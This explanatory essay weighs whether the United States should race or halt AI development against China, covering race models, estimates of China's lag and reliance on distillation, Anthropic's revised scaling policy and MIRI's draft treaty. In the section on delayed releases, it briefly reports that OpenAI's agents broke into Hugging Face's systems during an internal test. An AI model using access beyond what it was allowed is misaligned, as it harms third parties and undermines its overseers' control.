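In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern Branwen asks people who want to race what they would do after winning. Suppose America builds AGI about a year before China, and China's leaders, seeing that it works, declare an emergency and start a crash programme. Branwen considers several ways America could use its lead. It could sabotage Chinese laboratories by hacking them, persuade the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on China, license its AGI to Beijing, or simply enjoy a year of very fast economic growth. He doesn't count asking the AGI for a better idea as a plan. He suspects that governments would choose some easier stopgap and that China would catch up.

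Aschenbrenner proposes that America use its lead to impose safety rules and then offer China a share of the benefits. This plan depends on China accepting the offer before it catches up, and on America being willing to use force if China refuses. A short lead can matter a great deal. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* notes that America's brief nuclear monopoly was enough to win the Second World War, though its enemies soon had nuclear weapons too. But America was already at war and willing to use the bomb, and it did not use its monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building one. In the arms race that followed, President Kennedy put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis ending in nuclear war at between one in three and even, according to AI Frontiers.

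Winning the race could also damage the winner's own democracy. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence can overpower foreign armies, the few people who control it can use it to overpower their own country, which would make a coup much easier. A race makes this worse because the winner would have built its AI quickly and in secret, without public oversight.

### A mathematical model of a race

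Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of how competition erodes safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. The model has five variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- µ is the importance of capability. When µ is large, a skilled team usually wins however careful it is. When µ is small, a team can win by taking risks.
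- s is a team's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's score is c − s, so precautions slow the team down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 point if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given the other teams' choices, which is a Nash equilibrium.

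In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one of n teams lowers its safety level, s, by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, where e is the enmity between teams. But it would have won one race in n anyway, and in those races its risk of disaster is now higher by ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(e × n). If that formula gives more than 1, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise, doubling either the number of teams or the enmity between them halves the level of safety.

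Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster under their formulas, with an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

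More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors. When µ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking, is 10, the risk of disaster falls from 0.75% with two teams to 0.04% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing more about capabilities also raises the risk. The risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Whether it is lower when teams know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the other variables. At the highest enmity, with µ at 2, two teams face a 42% risk if they know both capabilities and a 33% risk if each knows only its own.

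When every team has full information, the leading team's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A leader can therefore be careful if its rival is far behind, but not if the two are close. This supports Lawfare's conclusion that the United States and China should race less if they are nearly level. But it also supports hawks who want a longer American lead, and Armstrong and colleagues' advice that teams should merge could favour a single national project over several competing companies.

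The model leaves out some of what matters most to halt advocates. Its teams can't choose to stop, so it can't show whether better information would help rivals agree on a halt, though Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy makes trust harder to build. The model also assumes that full precautions remove all danger. MIRI thinks present methods would probably fail even if developers were careful. If that is right, the race does most of its harm by bringing superintelligence sooner, before anyone has found better methods.

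### An example with two countries

Invented numbers can illustrate when a race is worth joining. Unlike the calculation in the previous section, this example assumes that racing itself changes the chance of disaster. An American win is worth 1 to the United States, a Chinese win 0.5, a disaster 0, and a halt by both countries 0.8. America wins 80% of the races that avoid disaster, so such a race is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 on average.

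In the low-risk case, the chance of disaster is 10% if both countries race and 5% if China goes ahead alone, because nobody is pressing China to hurry. Racing is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and halting alone is worth 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. The last column adds the case in which America cheats on a halt and goes ahead alone, assuming this is as risky as China doing so.

| Chance of disaster (both race / one country alone) | Both race | Only America halts | Both halt | Only America races |
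|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 5% | 0.81 | 0.475 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 60% / 50% | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 90% / 80% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

In the first row, racing is slightly better for America than a mutual halt. A mutual halt becomes better when the chance of disaster in a race is above about 11%. PauseAI quotes survey figures for AI researchers with a mean of about 14%, which is above that threshold, and a median of 5%, which is below it.

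In the second row, a mutual halt is by far the best outcome, but halting alone is worse than racing, so America should want an agreement and keep racing if it can't get one. If America has to stop first and hope that China follows, stopping is still better than racing as long as the chance that China will follow is above 20%.

In the third row, halting alone is slightly better than racing. Both outcomes are terrible, but if America joined the race, it would halve the chance of avoiding disaster, from 20% to 10%. With these values, halting alone is better than racing only if joining the race cuts the chance of avoiding disaster by at least 44%. Someone who thinks disaster is almost certain whether one country races or two has little reason to prefer one to the other.

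The last column is a test of Katzke and Futerman's claim that the race is a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat. In a trust dilemma, each side wants to cooperate as long as it expects the other to. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that trusted the other to hold back would therefore hold back too, because 10 is better than 2.

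The second row of the example has the same structure, since America would get 0.80 from keeping the agreement and 0.50 from breaking it. In the first row, however, America would get 0.95 from breaking it. Breaking the agreement is better for a country whenever it would face less than a 20% chance of disaster by going ahead alone. Katzke and Futerman say that a "non-negligible" probability of war, loss of control or political upheaval is enough for both countries to prefer restraint, but in this example a 5% risk is not enough unless governments are more cautious than the example assumes.

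The side that is behind has more to gain from an agreement. If China values its own win at 1 and an American win at 0.5, then in the low-risk case racing is worth 0.54 to China and a mutual halt is worth 0.8. So China would want a deal that America would narrowly prefer to refuse.

### A simulation that favours racing

A contributor to an online forum wrote a simulation expecting it to show that racing was a mistake, but it showed the opposite. The simulation draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, repeats this many thousands of times, and averages the results. Extinction scores 0, and an international consortium building the AI without time pressure scores 1. The average inputs were as follows.

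| Who builds it first | Chance of catastrophe | Value if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| United States, in a race | 10% | 0.95 |
| China, in a race | 20% | 0.80 |
| China, without a race | 15% | 0.85 |
| International consortium | 2% | 1.00 |

Racing had an average value of 0.754, and conceding the race to China had an average value of 0.722. The simulation then let America press for the consortium instead of racing. With a 10% chance of success, the value was 0.748, slightly below racing, and with a 20% chance it was 0.774. Pressing for the consortium matches racing at about a 12% chance of success.

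The averages imply that America wins only a little over half of its races. If it won 80%, as in the illustration above, racing would be worth about 0.81, and the consortium would need roughly a 35% chance of success. A clear American lead therefore strengthens the case for racing in this simulation.

The result is much more sensitive to the chance of catastrophe. If the American figure rises from 10% to about 16% and nothing else changes, racing loses its advantage. The simulation's author privately thought the risk was about 55%. The author also assumed that success at alignment depends mostly on how hard the problem is rather than on effort, so racing raises the risk from a Chinese AI only from 15% to 20%. But in the same table, a consortium that takes its time is five times safer than an American race. If going slowly helps that much, racing should add more risk than the author assumed.

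The comparison also treats asking for an agreement as an alternative to racing, but a government could do both. America could offer to stop if China stops, and keep racing until China accepts. *China won't win the AI race* similarly says that such arguments, with carefully chosen numbers, can justify racing as long as there is no coordination, but that people who accept them should regret the race and look for a way out.

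### How competition changed Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic's safety policy is a chance to check the argument against real behaviour. In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish such a policy. It said it would temporarily stop training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Eleven other companies later adopted similar policies. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a version that no longer promises a pause.

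Anthropic's reasoning resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". One executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

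The new policy still includes a conditional promise to delay development. It applies if Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model, roughly one that can do the work of large, top-tier research teams, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. Anthropic would then wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Similarly, the leading team in the race model is only as careful as its lead allows. Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' precautions if all those with comparable models have strong ones.

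Anthropic also no longer plans to reach on its own the level of security that would stop hostile governments from stealing its models, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic now recommends that level for the whole industry. If other companies don't adopt that level, China will find it easier to copy American models.

For halt advocates, this is a very clear admission that competition weakens safety commitments, and it comes from a company known for its concern with safety. The evidence is limited, though, because Anthropic had not faced the situation that would have triggered a pause, and it kept its existing safeguards. Williams and Freund already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused. A footnote in the old policy let the company relax its precautions in an extreme emergency, and a 2024 revision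 widened this to cover competitors who reached a dangerous level without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, made the same point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), though he accepted that people could easily have thought the promise was binding. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Yudkowsky as saying he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had any faith in the policy.

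Williams and Freund see some benefit in the change. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could have meant a costly pause. Under the new one, Anthropic must publish regular reports on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it thinks fit.

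The episode is better evidence about racing between companies than between countries. Anthropic blamed other developers in general, and its closest competitors, OpenAI and Google, are American. Williams and Freund argue that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation. An American law could make those companies slow down together without China's agreement, but it would not bind the Chinese company DeepSeek.

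## What would happen if the United States stopped alone?

Most halt advocates do not want the United States to stop alone. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten quotes two of them in his dialogue on pausing AI. Yudkowsky's book rejects the idea that one country should "unilaterally cease AI research and fall behind". He wants enough major powers to declare themselves willing to stop that none of them loses by agreeing. David Krueger, the keynote speaker at pause protests held shortly before Alexander wrote, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause, then America and China, and then the rest of the world. He pointed out that "no step here" has the United States pausing unilaterally.

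There are exceptions. PauseAI calls on single countries to start now, and even on California, because almost all the leading AI companies are there. But it concedes that countries will not risk their competitive advantage for long if others carry on. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US goes further. She wrote on an online forum that everyone has a moral duty not to advance dangerous capabilities, whether or not others stop. She added, speaking for herself and not her organisation, that an American pause would make the world safer than no pause, because other countries would have no American research to imitate and would need longer to make the same discoveries themselves.

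Another participant, who supports international agreements, replied that a pause by America alone would raise the risk, because a smaller lead would leave less time for alignment when the most powerful systems arrive, which is when time matters most. He likewise favours treaties that cut nuclear arsenals but would not want NATO to destroy all its own weapons first. He agreed that an American pause would slow China somewhat, but he still expected the gap to narrow and most of the slowing to come early, when it matters least.

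In the previous section's payoff example, racing was also better than halting alone unless disaster was almost certain, but that result was based on the assumption that China would go ahead. How fast China could advance if the United States stopped depends on how far behind it is and how much it learns from American models.

### How far behind is China?

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, describes two ways to measure the gap between American and Chinese AI. The backward-looking gap is how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese models are now. The forward-looking gap is how long Chinese labs will need to match today's best American model. Most published figures are for the backward-looking gap, which researchers can work out from test scores. Estimating how long the United States would keep its lead if it stopped alone requires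 the forward-looking gap, which can only be forecast.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures how far Chinese models have trailed American ones by combining the results of many tests into one index. For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese model and finds when the best American model last scored the same or lower, counting a difference of up to one point as a tie. The gap was longest, at 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4.

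Other estimates are less transparent or rest on different tests. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's draft treaty, gives a round figure for the time an American pause "might buy" before the nearest Chinese company catches up. David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar", gave his figure while arguing that "every month counts" and that America should not have an AI regulator like the one that approves its medicines. He did not explain where the figure came from, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

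The size of the measured American lead depends heavily on the test. Havard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, found that the lead nearly doubled on private tests, whose questions are unpublished. He told Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* that Chinese labs appear, possibly unwittingly, to "teach to the test". The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro did worse in private testing than DeepSeek had claimed. CAISI concluded that the gap was widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that the agency probably has a political agenda and that an independent index showed a steady gap. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that Britain's AI Security Institute compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the leading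 companies' closed models and found that the gap was shrinking.

All these comparisons use released models. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, adds about two months to the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for months while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out.

| Who estimates the gap | Months | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | About 6 | Time that an American pause might buy |
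| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 | Index of many tests |
| CAISI in 2026, reported by The Decoder | About 8 | Its own tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Sacks in June 2026, on Fox Business | 6 to 9 | None given |
| Tveit Ihle in June 2026, in Hindustan Times | 4 to 6, or 8 to 10 | Public tests, or private tests |
| UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, reported by NDTV | 4 to 7, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 | Open-weight models against closed ones |
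| ChinaTalk, December 2026 | About 9 | Epoch AI's average plus two months for unreleased models |

### How much does China depend on American models?

Given how few chips China has, its models are surprisingly good. ChinaTalk explains this with an estimate by the Institute for Progress, and the reasoning runs as follows:

1. The leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad.
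2. In the past, AI capabilities have risen with computing power at a rate that would turn this advantage into a lead of about 13 months.
3. The measured lead is only about half as long.
4. Distillation of American models recovers about 6.5 months. The Institute for Progress bases this on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model.
5. Without American models to learn from, China would therefore be about 13 months behind.
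6. If American labs bring out better models more slowly, Chinese labs have less to learn from, and they slow down too.

A sixteenfold increase in computing power is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. Recovering 6.5 months is equivalent to two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

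Distillation is only one way to benefit from being second, so ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after cyclists who ride behind others to escape the wind. A lab that waits a few months can buy the same training data much more cheaply. It can also read what others publish, hear gossip or receive stolen secrets, and it knows which ideas work. Epoch AI gives the example of a small academic team that nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that China gains somewhat more than 6.5 months in total.

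Chinese labs distil American models on a large scale. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from universities into mainstream industry, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*.

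Distillation is valuable because it lets a lab skip the most expensive part of training. American companies now spend more than half of their computing power on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many ways to solve a problem and training rewards the ones that work. A lab that uses distillation can train directly on the successful answers. One small DeepSeek model raised its score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's own best model. That result shows how well distillation works, but not how much Chinese labs gain from American models.

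ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, provides more direct evidence. In July 2026 its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff not to distil other companies' models, though he acknowledged that this was making ByteDance fall behind. He may have wanted to avoid angering the White House, but the Chinese outlet LatePost also reported that he thought distillation would let China close the gap but never truly take the lead. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* compares this to the Soviet Union, which copied American chips and never caught up.

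### What could be wrong with this estimate?

The most direct objection is that Chinese progress doesn't come mainly from copying American models. The blogger Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that distillation helps models learn to reason but thinks it is far from the main cause of that progress. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, and DeepSeek has found important ways to use chips more efficiently. If skill explains much of China's progress, an American slowdown would slow China much less than if its labs relied on copying. ChinaTalk replies that labs with more chips can run more experiments, so there is little reason to expect Chinese labs to find better methods faster. When Chinese labs do find better methods, American labs can use them too.

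The ratio of 16 is also uncertain. The AI Futures Project expects China to stay three to six months behind while America has about five times as much computing power. At three and a quarter months per doubling, five times the computing power would give a lead of only seven or eight months, before accounting for any copying. America would then have a smaller lead to give up than ChinaTalk thinks.

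China's computing power also depends heavily on American policy. 80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of it to come from American chips by the end of 2027. Some Chinese companies buy the chips legally or smuggle them in, but the largest source is renting them abroad, mostly in South-East Asia. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. Washington announced further restrictions on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026.

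American labs are also trying to stop distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for users who seem to be harvesting answers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects them to find ways around it. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign addresses, and a customer who uses Claude for programming still sees its code and the actions it takes. If the defences hold, the American lead should grow towards 13 months. Chinese progress would then depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow China less, but the United States would start with a longer lead.

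The estimate is based on how capabilities have grown in the past, so it could fail if AI starts doing AI research. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese labs have gained the most from following American ones in programming by AI agents, which is also the skill an AI would need to help build its successor. With good enough programming agents, Chinese labs might be able to speed up their own research without more American help. Some Chinese researchers doubt this because they think recursive self-improvement may require sophisticated infrastructure that labs relying on distillation won't have.

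### Safety rules

Safety rules, delayed releases and a full stop would have very different effects on the American lead, though critics of AI regulation often treat them as the same threat. In a 2025 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander considered the rules that legislators were then discussing. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish safety policies, test whether their models could help cause mass deaths, report dangerous results and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers.

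Alexander estimated the cost from the budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models for dangerous abilities, which he put at $5 million and $15 million a year. He guessed that OpenAI might have to spend $25 million on similar tests and that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add 0.1% or less to the training cost. People at AI labs told him that staff time, complexity and delay would cost more, and suggested 1% of training costs. He allowed another 1% for the next round of rules, such as outside audits. If America could train a model ten times as large as China's best before these rules, it could train one about 9.8 times as large afterwards.

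That difference is worth about three days of progress by the Institute for Progress's estimate. It is worth about six by Alexander's most generous estimate, which assumes that a tenfold advantage gives a two-year lead. If Washington instead sold China enough advanced chips to cut the advantage from tenfold to twofold, it would lose more than seven months. Alexander also thinks some rules could help America. For example, SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect the weights of unreleased models, and good protection helps keep out Chinese spies.

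Rohit Krishnan accepts most of these points but not the conclusion. In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he argues that Alexander's estimate holds only if a company can keep safety work separate from everything else, and that no company can. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees work in its legal department, and Krishnan thinks they slow the business by far more than their 2.5% share of staff, though he admits they may prevent enough trouble to be worth it. He also worries that ambitious young researchers will avoid companies with a lot of compliance work, and that each rule will lead to more.

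Krishnan's other main objection is to Alexander's view of China's plans. Alexander thinks Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence and are content to follow closely behind America while putting AI into factories and robots. Krishnan calls this an unstable assumption, because Beijing can redirect huge sums of money quickly when it sees a strategic opportunity. Alexander acknowledged that the head of DeepSeek, Liang Wenfeng, already believes in superintelligence.

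Krishnan is probably right that 1–2% is too low, but he doesn't offer a figure of his own. If rules made American labs 10% slower at everything, which is much worse than Alexander expects, they would lose about five weeks of progress a year, and China would need almost six years to close a seven-month gap at its present speed. Five weeks would matter much more if AI started to improve itself rapidly. Krishnan thinks that is when a close race and burdensome rules would lead to disaster, though he doesn't consider it very likely. He wants people to argue about particular rules instead of being for or against AI safety regulation in general.

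### Delayed releases and limits on computing power

A government could also require companies to test new models for longer before release. ChinaTalk argues that this could shrink America's real lead only slightly or not at all. If copying American models gains China about six months, and American labs hold each model back for an extra six months, Chinese labs have to learn from older models and lose roughly what they had gained.

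By ChinaTalk's figures, Chinese labs that copied nothing would be about 13 months behind the best American work. If American companies delayed their releases by a year, the models they sell would therefore be only about a month ahead. Their unreleased models would still have the full lead. The companies would lose revenue during the delay, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

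Delayed releases do little to address the concerns of people who want a halt, because a delay doesn't slow the development of more capable systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test, and a longer wait before public release would not have prevented the break-in.

Limits on computing power would slow development itself. Suppose the leading American labs gave up half of theirs, so that their advantage over China fell from 16 times to 8. Their lead from computing power alone would fall from 13 months to about 10. If China recovered half of that by copying, it would be about five months behind. If copying were still worth a full 6.5 months, it would be only about three months behind. Giving up three-quarters would leave a lead of between zero and three months. ChinaTalk's conclusion that America would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it therefore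 seems reasonable for moderate cuts, but less so for deep ones. ChinaTalk also considers limits on using AI to automate AI research. Their effect on the lead is harder to estimate, since nobody knows how much that automation will speed research up.

### A full stop

In a full stop, American labs would stop training more powerful models, but people could keep using existing ones. The figures for drafting suggest a rough range for how long China would need to catch up. Chinese labs would start about six and a half months behind. They could keep copying the American models already on sale, so at their present speed they would catch up in about that time, which is close to MIRI's figure. If Washington cut off access and copying stopped helping, they would have to rely on their own computing power, and catching up could take closer to 13 months. Stolen model weights would shorten either period,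 and tighter chip controls would lengthen it.

A halt that left the chip trade alone might even help China. American companies are now so short of chips that they buy almost every chip that isn't sold to a Chinese customer. If they stopped their largest training runs, chip makers and data centres would have spare capacity, and Chinese companies would be obvious customers for it.

Once China caught up, it would have nobody to follow. Some experts compare China to a water-skier, who may sometimes go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. The comparison fits an American slowdown better than a full stop, because a skier sinks when the boat stops, whereas Chinese labs have their own chips and talented researchers. They would probably advance more slowly without a leader, as Elmore expects, but nothing in ChinaTalk's calculation suggests that they would stop.

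An American halt could still reduce the danger if it changed what China wanted to do. China might feel less need to hurry and stop as well, or it might gain a large enough lead to feel it could be careful. One participant in the discussion with Elmore suggested imagining that China had credibly stopped first and asking whether that would be good for the world. Many Americans would probably say yes. But President Trump has rejected even a slowdown, so it is hard to imagine Washington stopping in response, and an advocate of a unilateral halt has to explain why Beijing would behave differently.

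A lone halt would be most useful if researchers could solve alignment in the time gained, or if governments could use that time to negotiate. Six to 13 months is very little time for alignment if MIRI is right that the work might take decades. Scher and colleagues think that even a joint American and Chinese halt would last only until the next closest country caught up, probably within a couple of years, unless the two governments enforced it everywhere else.

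## What would a US–China agreement contain?

An agreement would have to cover much more than the training runs of a few famous companies, because a third country or a secret domestic project could carry on even if the United States and China both stopped. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a full draft treaty of fifteen articles, with notes on each. They took many clauses from agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons, and they describe their numbers as best guesses that negotiators would have to revise.

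Article I bars every member from building superintelligence or letting anyone in its territory build it. Here, superintelligence means an AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because no inspector could safely test for that ability, Article II presumes that anyone who trains AI above the permitted limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, whatever their stated purpose.

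### Who would be in charge

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could admit others later. The Council would act only by consensus, so each country would have a veto. Its members would pay for a Coalition Technical Body, whose experts would write and update the detailed rules. The head of this body could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

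Scher and colleagues keep the Council small so that the rules can keep up with the technology. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, has 191 parties and has never been amended. The drawback is that countries such as India or France would have to accept limits that the US and China could rewrite without them. Scher and colleagues accept that powerful countries will join only if it suits their interests, and they leave negotiators to decide which other countries get a seat.

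Taiwan is another difficulty, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which lets the agency inspect Taiwan's nuclear sites even though Taiwan is not a party to the NPT.

### The limits on training

| FLOP used in training | Rule |
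|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Developers report the run in advance, use only approved techniques, and need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^23, for further training of a model that already exists | Banned |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They instead propose limiting the amount of computation used in training, which is easier to define and measure. They set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and a limit that is too high could be fatal.

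Several well-known models already exceed the agreement's training limit of 10^24 FLOP. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took about 5 × 10^24. By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the limit. GPT-4 took more than ten times the limit, so the agreement would bar companies from training another model with that much compute.

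People could keep using old models. Developers have published many of those above the limit, and nobody can recall them. Scher and colleagues therefore set a separate, lower limit on further training, which would stop people from making a powerful old model much more capable.

American and Chinese inspectors could each refuse or demand changes to any training run in the middle band, in either country. The developer would have to show them its code and data, though they could not take copies away. Either government could therefore delay a university experiment in the other country. The Technical Body could exempt safe work such as medical software and self-driving cars, but either country could veto an exemption.

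### Why sixteen chips?

To prevent people from secretly evading the limit on training, Article V requires members to move every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared sites, where inspectors can monitor their use. The H100, an Nvidia chip, is the draft's unit of computing power. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university lab. Very few private individuals own that much computing power.

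The cap follows from how long a hidden cluster would need to reach each limit. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and about twice as many on less precise 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training on chips that are busy half the time:

- Speed of the cluster: 16 × 1,978 trillion × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second.
- Time to 10^22 FLOP: 10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) = 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.
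- Time to 10^24 FLOP: a hundred times longer, or two years.

With 16-bit numbers, the same cluster would need 14.6 days and four years. The shorter times are the ones to plan for, because anyone cheating would choose the faster method. The draft also counts every 8-bit operation in full, so using lower precision would not help anyone stay under a limit.

Somebody with 16 hidden chips could enter the monitored band within about a week, but would need two years to reach the banned level and about six to match DeepSeek-V3. The 16-chip cap protects less well against further training of existing models, because the limit for that is ten times lower and the same cluster would pass it in 73 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the cap might have to fall to eight chips, but smaller clusters are harder to find.

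Larger clusters are faster, so governments would have to find them first. The table gives the time for each cluster size, under the same assumptions, and the date by which Scher and colleagues want clusters of that size registered.

| H100-equivalent chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
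| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

Each deadline falls at about the time when a cluster that started on the first day could finish a banned run, except for the very largest clusters, which are hard to hide. Article V of the treaty gives members 120 days to find and move every cluster above the cap, but this timetable allows two years for the smallest. If two years is realistic, every member would breach Article V after four months.

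The cap would also fail if violators could link many small clusters over the internet. Ten clusters of 16 chips, linked with no loss of speed, would reach 10^24 FLOP in 73 days. The draft therefore counts chips that work on the same task as one cluster, wherever they are, and restricts research into training across separate sites.

### Limits on research and chip-making

Limits on computation would become less effective if researchers kept finding methods that need less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold every year. At that rate, in a little over two years 10^24 FLOP would achieve what 10^25 achieves now. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

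Article VIII restricts research into better ways to train general AI, training across scattered sites, more efficient AI chips and better ways to manufacture them. The Technical Body would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on particular uses of AI, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue as long as it did not make AI more capable in general.

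Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Their main precedent for doing so is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the start, even if a private citizen discovers it. Whether that is constitutional remains unsettled. The government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, which might have decided the question, before the Supreme Court could rule. Restricting AI research would be harder, because tens of thousands of people attend the main conferences and the basic methods are in textbooks. The draft leaves penalties to each country. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might treat deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

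Under Article VI, inspectors would follow new AI chips from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but selling chipmaking machines would require the consent of the whole Council. This is because a chip lasts only a few years, while a factory could supply a country long after that country left the agreement. The Council could also cap the number of chips the world makes each year.

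The clauses on chip-making would favour the United States more than the rest of the draft does. Washington could veto any sale of advanced chip-making machines to China, and Chinese engineers would have to stop research that might let them do without those machines. Beijing wants its own chip industry, so these clauses could be among the hardest to negotiate.

### Cheats, leavers and outsiders

If Washington suspected a secret project in a Chinese data centre, it would notify Beijing under Article XI of the draft. Beijing would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days in total to explain. If Washington found the explanation unsatisfactory, it could take the matter to the Council, which could demand closer monitoring, make China give up hardware or call for sanctions. But the Council acts by consensus, and the draft has no rule against a country voting on its own case, so either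 country could block a finding against itself.

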